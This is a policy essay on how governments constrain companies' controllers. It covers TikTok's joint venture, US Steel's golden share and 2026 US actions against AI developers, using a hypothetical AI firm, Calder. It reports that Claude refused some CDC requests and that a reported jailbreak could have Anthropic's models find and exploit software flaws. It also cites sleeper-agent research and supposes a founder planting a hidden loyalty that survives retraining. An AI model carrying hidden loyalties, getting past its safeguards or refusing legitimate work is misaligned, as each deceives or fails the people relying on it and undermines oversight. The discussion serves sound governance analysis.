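In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act as applied to TikTok two days before the deadline, and no justice dissented. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of speech applied. It then held that the government had an important interest in keeping Americans' data from China, and that the act did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The appeals court had already rejected TikTok's claims that Congress had punished it without a trial and taken its property.

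Part of the Court's reasoning would help officials who wanted to transfer the votes of Calder's founder. The Court noted that TikTok had identified no case in which the Court treated regulation of corporate control as direct regulation of speech, and it hesitated to do so for the first time. But it also emphasized that its decision was narrow, and it relied on China's status as a foreign adversary.

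The Court avoided the government's other argument, that China might use the algorithm to manipulate what people see. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad the Court had avoided it. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. Congress would not need this argument to restrain Calder's founder because she might use models for hacking, but it would if its concern were that she might make a popular model favor her politics. In that case, she would have free-speech rights that a foreign government lacks.

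### The joint venture of January 2026

ByteDance did not sell by the deadline. Trump, who had returned to office, repeatedly postponed enforcement, which Markey considers illegal. On September 25, 2025, Trump signed an order approving a proposed joint venture as a qualified divestiture, and the companies completed the deal in January 2026.

Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake, and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15 percent. Other new investors hold 5 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and Fortune (2025) reported that affiliates of its existing investors would get another 30.1 percent. ByteDance and these affiliates therefore hold half of the company, although ByteDance's own stake is below the 20 percent limit that the White House announced.

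Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists seven directors, most of them American. According to TechInformed, ByteDance selects one of the seven and has no place on the security committee. One director is Shou Chew, chief executive of TikTok's worldwide business, and most of the others come from the investors. The announcement describes only Raul Fernandez, who chairs the security committee, as independent.

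The 2022 draft would have left ByteDance as the owner but given it no directors. The joint venture reduced ByteDance's stake but gave it a seat on a board with much closer ties to the owners. The security committee includes an executive of MGX, a foreign investor, although a cleared company's committee would have no seat for a foreign investor's representative. Oracle owns part of the business, has a director on its board, and helps inspect its code. DCSA would probably object to that combination too.

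ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains it on data from US users, stores it in Oracle's cloud and reviews the code. The joint venture also decides how to moderate content. ByteDance's global operation kept the US e-commerce, advertising and marketing businesses (Quartz, 2026). Fortune (2026) concluded that the result looked a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, and that ByteDance would continue to earn meaningful revenue from it.

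Markey opposed the 2024 act because he thought it would force TikTok offline, but he argues that the license is the kind of continuing relationship Congress tried to forbid. He imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security fix. The joint venture would have to choose between protecting users immediately and taking the time to inspect the code properly. He also asks how much of the algorithm the company will retrain and when. Shepardson noted in May 2026 that ByteDance had disclosed few details about the divestiture.

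The government's answer relies on the ownership limit, ByteDance's single director, and Oracle's role as security partner. The joint venture also says outside experts will audit and certify its data protection. These are real restrictions, and the arrangement kept a popular service running. But without the license terms or the inspection results, outsiders cannot tell how much influence ByteDance still has over the algorithm.

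The TikTok joint venture shows that the government can change who controls a mass-market service even when the sensitive software is central to the product, rather than confined to a separate secret division that DCSA could isolate, as at Harrow Signal. But the new owners still depend on whoever writes the software. If officials moved Calder's models into a new company, that company would need either Calder's researchers or a license for their future work.

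Retraining would be a weaker safeguard at Calder than at TikTok. A frontier model costs far more to train from scratch than TikTok's recommendation algorithm, so the new company would probably start from Calder's existing weights. In 2024, researchers found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove hidden behavior they had trained into "sleeper agent" models, so a hidden loyalty to Calder's founder might also survive retraining.

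### US Steel's golden share

In December 2023, Japan's largest steelmaker, Nippon Steel, agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. Officials worried that Nippon might eventually cut American steel production, which the United States needs for infrastructure and defense. CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation, and President Biden blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025. Trump ordered a new review in April. On June 13 he allowed the sale on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and the sale closed five days later.

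The companies' announcement described the main terms. They would invest about $11 billion in US Steel by the end of 2028 and keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh. Most directors and the chief executive would be US citizens. Nippon became the owner of the entire company, but US Steel issued a "golden share" to the government. A golden share is a single share that carries special powers, usually vetoes, with little or no economic stake. This one lets the government appoint an independent director and requires the consent of the president, or someone he designates, for these decisions:

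- reducing or delaying the promised investments
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- moving its legal home outside the United States
- transferring production or jobs abroad
- buying competing businesses in the United States
- closing or idling certain US plants before agreed dates, apart from some temporary shutdowns
- certain decisions about trade, labor and buying materials abroad

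The FOCI rules leave most of these decisions to the owner, but at US Steel the government treated civilian production itself as the security interest.

The government's veto power soon changed a routine production plan. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, though it intended to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. US Steel reversed its decision without a formal veto.

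Lutnick defended the golden share as a way to guarantee investment and protect American jobs. Nippon said the terms left it enough freedom to manage the business. Free-market critics compared the arrangement to partial nationalization and warned that it would discourage foreign investors. The United Steelworkers union, which had opposed the sale, objected to the personal power the golden share gave Trump. US Steel's charter names him as the person who exercises the consent rights while he is president, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

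The workers at Granite City were better protected than they would have been by a promise from Nippon. But a company that must keep unneeded capacity running has less money for its better plants, and a politician can care about a particular town for reasons that have little to do with national security.

### What a veto can do

Golden shares are much older than the US Steel agreement. The British government kept them in many of the companies it privatized in the 1980s, and it still has one in BAE Systems. That share protects rules that require BAE's chief executive to be British and bar any foreign holder from controlling more than 15 percent of the votes. China uses a similar device. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint a director.

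Two European Court of Justice rulings from June 2002 offer some guidance on how to write such powers. The court rejected France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the government could refuse large share purchases without applying precise criteria. It accepted Belgium's powers over two gas companies. Belgian ministers could oppose only certain decisions affecting energy supply, had to act within a time limit and give reasons, and were subject to court review. These cases concerned European rules on the movement of capital and do not bind the United States. By their standard, the US Steel list is specific about which decisions need the president's consent but vague about when the president should refuse it.

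Unlike DCSA's threat to withdraw a clearance, a golden share can work even if the government is not a large customer, because the veto is in the company's charter and a Delaware court can treat an act that violates the charter as void. Congress could give a public body one share in Calder, with no dividend. Calder would then need that body's consent to sell its model weights, move them abroad or change the powers of its board.

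Those decisions leave contracts or board resolutions behind, just as a plant closure leaves idle furnaces and a union complaint. A founder's secret use of an unreleased model may leave only a log entry, so the holder of the golden share would still need embedded evaluators or a split key to know there was something to veto.

Who holds Calder's share would matter at least as much as which decisions it covers. If the president held it personally, it would give more power to one of the people Forethought worries about. The Belgian conditions would limit this danger, especially if Congress gave the share to an independent body and let a court review each refusal.

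### Scoring the cases

The table compares both cases with the five reasons to doubt that the defense rules would fit AI developers.

| Reason for doubt | TikTok | US Steel | Effect on the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classified contract | CFIUS used a past purchase; Congress then named the company in a law | CFIUS reviewed a proposed purchase | Much weaker |
| Mostly domestic controllers | Chinese parent | Japanese buyer | Unchanged |
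| The product is the sensitive asset | The algorithm runs the whole service, and ByteDance still licenses it | Officials wanted to protect production throughout the company | Weaker, although TikTok's separation is incomplete |
| Very large business | About 170 million US users | About $15.6 billion in sales in 2024 | Somewhat weaker |
| Fast-changing product | Frequent updates make inspection difficult | Plants change over years | Unchanged |

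The evidence on size is mixed. US Steel's sales for all of 2024 were slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A few vetoes over a company of any size are also much easier to administer than daily supervision of its software, which TikTok's inspectors have to carry out.

Neither case shows how the government could constrain Calder's founder, who is American. Cleveland-Cliffs, an Ohio steelmaker, tried to buy US Steel in 2023. Antitrust officials could have examined that deal, but CFIUS could not have demanded a golden share. If the purchase had gone through, Cleveland-Cliffs could have closed Granite City without the president's consent, even though the steel and the workers would have been the same as under a foreign owner.

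TikTok's new structure has the same limit. If Oracle used its position to influence what Americans watch, the 2024 act would give the government no remedy, because Oracle is American. The act replaced a foreign controller with mostly domestic ones but did not insulate the service from their influence.

The government can sometimes get a stake in a domestic company by paying for it. In August 2025, it took about 10 percent of Intel, an American chipmaker, mainly in return for grants it had already promised. The deal did not require a foreign buyer, but it gave the government far less control than a golden share would, because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. An AI developer that wanted public money or land for data centers might accept a government veto in exchange. A developer that wanted nothing from the government could refuse, and officials would again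 need a new law.

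## Cases: how the US government intervened in AI companies in 2026

In 2026, US officials intervened in AI companies without waiting for a new law. They excluded one developer as a supplier, demanded export licenses for two models, asked for a slower release of another model, and persuaded six companies to sign a one-page list of promises.

| Intervention | Power used | Trigger | What it restricted | Outcome |
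|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic (February and March) | A presidential order and two procurement laws | Anthropic's refusal to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude | Sales to agencies and defense contractors | One designation struck down, the other upheld |
| Export letter to Anthropic (June 12) | Export control law | A reported way around a model's safeguards | Foreign access to two models | Withdrawn on June 30 |
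| Preview of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 26) | A request | OpenAI's planned launch | Who could use the model first | Public release on July 9 |
| White House accord (September 29) | A voluntary pledge | Growing concern about AI safety | Companies' own controls and audits | First deadlines on December 31 |

### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In fall 2025, the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

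On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats implied conflicting views of Anthropic, as a danger and as a supplier the government could not do without. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

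The formal decisions followed on March 3, under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers a similar risk from "any person." Unlike the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), FASCSA can therefore apply to a company with no foreign owner.

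Some agencies cut Anthropic off within hours. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

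#### The arguments on each side

The department's reasons changed during the litigation. In a March 2 memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk. When it became clear that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, officials argued instead that the company might secretly train unwanted behavior into the next version.

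The revised argument is stronger because tests can miss hidden behavior. Officials also had some examples of friction. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation to a defense software vendor, although Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection. Michael also said Anthropic wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits.

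Thayer (2026) made the department's case in general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that a military dependent on an AI supplier faces serious uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly, that the department could buy from someone else, and that officials were punishing it for criticizing them. Michael's conduct supported the last claim. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using it.

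#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over the Section 3252 designation and the public orders. It challenged the FASCSA designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in the California case, blocking the measures before her while the case continued. She left the department free to switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means.

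On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted. Section 3252 also required them to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record didn't show which measures they had considered. The department might have considered stricter tests of each new Claude model, for example. DCSA treats an insulated contractor very differently, looking for a mitigation agreement before it rules out the company.

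On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation because it did not want judges managing military purchases of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as "manipulating" it, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage," as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, rather than an American company that openly builds safety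 limits into its product.

The two rulings' interpretations of the statutes are compatible because the statutes use different words. Their findings on why officials acted are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI. Lin had more convincing evidence on this point, including Michael's email and the government's changing explanations. But the department's narrower worry, that a supplier can train limits into software that soldiers depend on, could be reasonable even if officials also wanted revenge.

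Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could extend well beyond AI. A cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills might count as a supply-chain risk, because it could also interfere with a system the government uses.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued in its petition that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases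 since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the broader ban, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defense contractors to keep complying with the designation, including by removing Claude from work on covered contracts when officials direct them to.

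#### What the dispute means for insulation

None of these measures changed who could vote Anthropic's shares or choose its directors. Officials wanted different contract terms, and when they did not get them, they tried to stop the company from selling to the government and its contractors. DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the same kinds of limits on Claude were in place, so it evidently did not consider those limits disqualifying under the ordinary clearance process.

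The dispute also illustrates one of the worries about Calder, the imaginary AI developer. If the Defense Department had approved the people who voted Anthropic's shares, it could have pressed them to accept "all lawful uses" without threatening the company in public. Amodei could refuse because he did not owe his job to the department. Someone who thinks the department was right might welcome that extra pressure, but Forethought considers a developer's ability to refuse the government a safeguard, and the pressure would weaken it.

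### A license to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls are usually published rules that apply to every seller of a listed product. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a license. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without a public comment period. In 2022, the department used this method to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

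On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received such a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Someone who used this method could have the model search for unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

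Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the license requirement did not cover. Foreign users are hard to identify because the email address and means of payment that usually come with an online account do not establish citizenship, and a business may give employees in several countries access through one contract.

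Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that relaxed the rule for Mythos 5. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not relax the rule for Fable 5, the version meant for the general public. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, 18 days after imposing it.

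#### Doubts about the department's authority

The department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks officials had some factual basis for fearing this, because the models could reportedly help with hacking. But the government had not previously used either power to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

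The law firm also questions whether using a model online is an export. A customer who sends Claude a question receives an answer but no weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside its rules if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that authority now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June 12 letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal may leave that question unanswered.

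If the department's reading is right, officials already have a fast way to restrict a private model without classifying it. They did not need a government contract or a foreign investor to use it. Calder has neither, so this partly answers the trigger problem there.

But the restriction depended on the user's nationality, so, like a technology control plan, it would not have affected Calder's American founder. Such an order might even strengthen her position, because for 18 days she could have had a powerful hacking tool that none of her customers could use. A foreign investor in Calder would have kept its shares and votes but would have needed a license to use the models.

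### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group instead of the public. In a statement that Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, the developer said it had shown the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government." OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

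It is unclear how much say officials had over the partners. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* describes the partners as "government-approved." The company's statement supports a weaker claim, since a developer can share a list of names without letting officials reject any of them. In both accounts, the limited release was the government's idea.

OpenAI appears to have acted without a legal order. Executive Order 14409 had called for a voluntary framework for early government access, but agencies had until about August 1 to design it. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The government had made Anthropic's models unavailable two weeks earlier, which probably gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate and made it hard to treat the request as entirely optional.

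The short delay may have given the partners time to fix software before many more people could use the model to attack it. But like any limit on releases, it did not affect what the developer's own executives could do with the model.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 is the only one of the four interventions that deals with how the companies govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed a single page at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers:

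- internal controls that monitor models in training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or getting unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor

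Trump called this self-policing. The signatories accepted no legal duty, and the text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time." Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would impose similar requirements for risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation, and Illinois requires safety audits. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

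On October 4, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI within 120 days. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, whose memo had supported the case for excluding Anthropic. The companies are therefore discussing AI policy with an official who also represents their largest potential military customer.

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by that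 date.

#### The accord's committee and a contractor's committee

The board committee resembles the government security committee that most insulated contractors must have. Both make directors who are supposed to be independent of management responsible for overseeing a specific risk. But the committees differ in who chooses their members and what happens if those members fail.

| Question | Accord's committee | Insulated contractor's committee |
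|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | Independent directors | Outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, plus board members who are cleared company officers |
| Who approves them? | The company | DCSA must approve the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees |
| What does it oversee? | Safety controls on AI models | Protection of classified information |
| Who reports to it? | The internal team and the outside auditor | The company's security officer advises it |
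| Does it report to the government? | The four layers include no such duty | Yes, every year, including accidental breaches |
| What if it fails? | No legal penalty | DCSA can add restrictions or invalidate the clearance |

The accord's committee covers a company's commercial models, whereas a defense security committee at an AI developer might cover only a small classified subsidiary. The accord's committee also exists whether or not the company's controllers are foreign. For both reasons, it suits a frontier developer better than the defense version does.

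The committee's independence will vary from company to company. Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta can use their votes to replace directors, so either man could soon replace the members of a committee that defied him. Replacing members would be harder at Anthropic and OpenAI, where a trust and a foundation choose most or all of the directors. DCSA's rules prevent a foreign owner from dismissing a proxy holder at will, but the accord has no equivalent protection.

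The committee, like the evaluators inside the companies, will look mostly for models that misbehave, not for executives who misuse them. It would learn that Calder's founder had built a hidden loyalty into a model only if the auditor tested for one.

In the accord's defense, it is three months old, and voluntary practices sometimes become law. A statute could keep the committee and the auditor and add what the accord lacks, such as protection against dismissal, a duty to report to an agency, and audits of executives' own use of models.

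### Fast action that left control alone

Officials acted much faster than they do under the FOCI rules. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth's ultimatum, and the formal designation came four days after he announced it. DCSA had taken 18 months to vet the same company. The Commerce Department made two models unavailable worldwide with one letter. So the government can act on a frontier developer within days, without first classifying the model.

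Acting quickly had drawbacks, though. A federal judge struck down most of the measures against Anthropic that came before her, and the export letter lasted less than three weeks. In both cases, officials acted before working out much of the legal justification. A president who wanted to misuse these powers could do a lot of damage before a court stopped him.

The interventions affected contracts, users and the timing of releases. Control of the companies either stayed the same or changed without the government's involvement. Anthropic's founders secured 50.1 percent of the general vote around the time of its November listing. The Defense Department still officially considered the company a national security risk then, but that designation gave the department no say in the change.

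### Proposals for a federal stake

Some politicians and executives have suggested that the government own part of the leading AI companies. In early June 2026, Trump confirmed that his team would look into ways to give the public "pieces" of them. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, cited a report that Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025 and that Anthropic was not part of the talks.

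By July, Altman had suggested a 5 percent stake. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* valued that stake at nearly $43 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

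A 5 percent stake would give the government a share of the profits but almost no control. At OpenAI, the foundation would still appoint every director. At Anthropic, 5 percent of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5 percent of the general vote. The government already owns a larger stake in Intel and has no board seats there. It could ask for a golden share instead, as it did at US Steel, but Altman's proposal was about money.

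Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger government role, with a 50 percent share in the companies and seats on their boards, according to Chivers (2026) in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* that his bill would give the government a way to influence how AI develops as well as a share of the gains.

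The board positions in Sanders's plan matter more than the percentage of shares, because even half the shares would not determine who controls each company. If Meta issued the government as many one-vote shares as all its existing shares, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 61 percent to a little over 40 percent. He would lose his majority but remain a powerful shareholder. The same stake in OpenAI would not let the government choose any directors unless Congress also changed the foundation's right to appoint them.

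Of these proposals, Sanders's comes closest to restraining a domestic controller, but it does so by making the government a controller too. Ownership insulation was supposed to avoid that by giving votes to people who don't answer to the owner or, in the versions that would suit Calder, to the president. Critics of federal stakes also point out that the government would be regulating companies whose profits it shared, so officials might hesitate to delay a lucrative model. Senators from both parties resisted Sanders's idea. John Fetterman, a Democrat, said the plan sounded "communist," and Ron Johnson, a Republican, did not want the government involved in private business.
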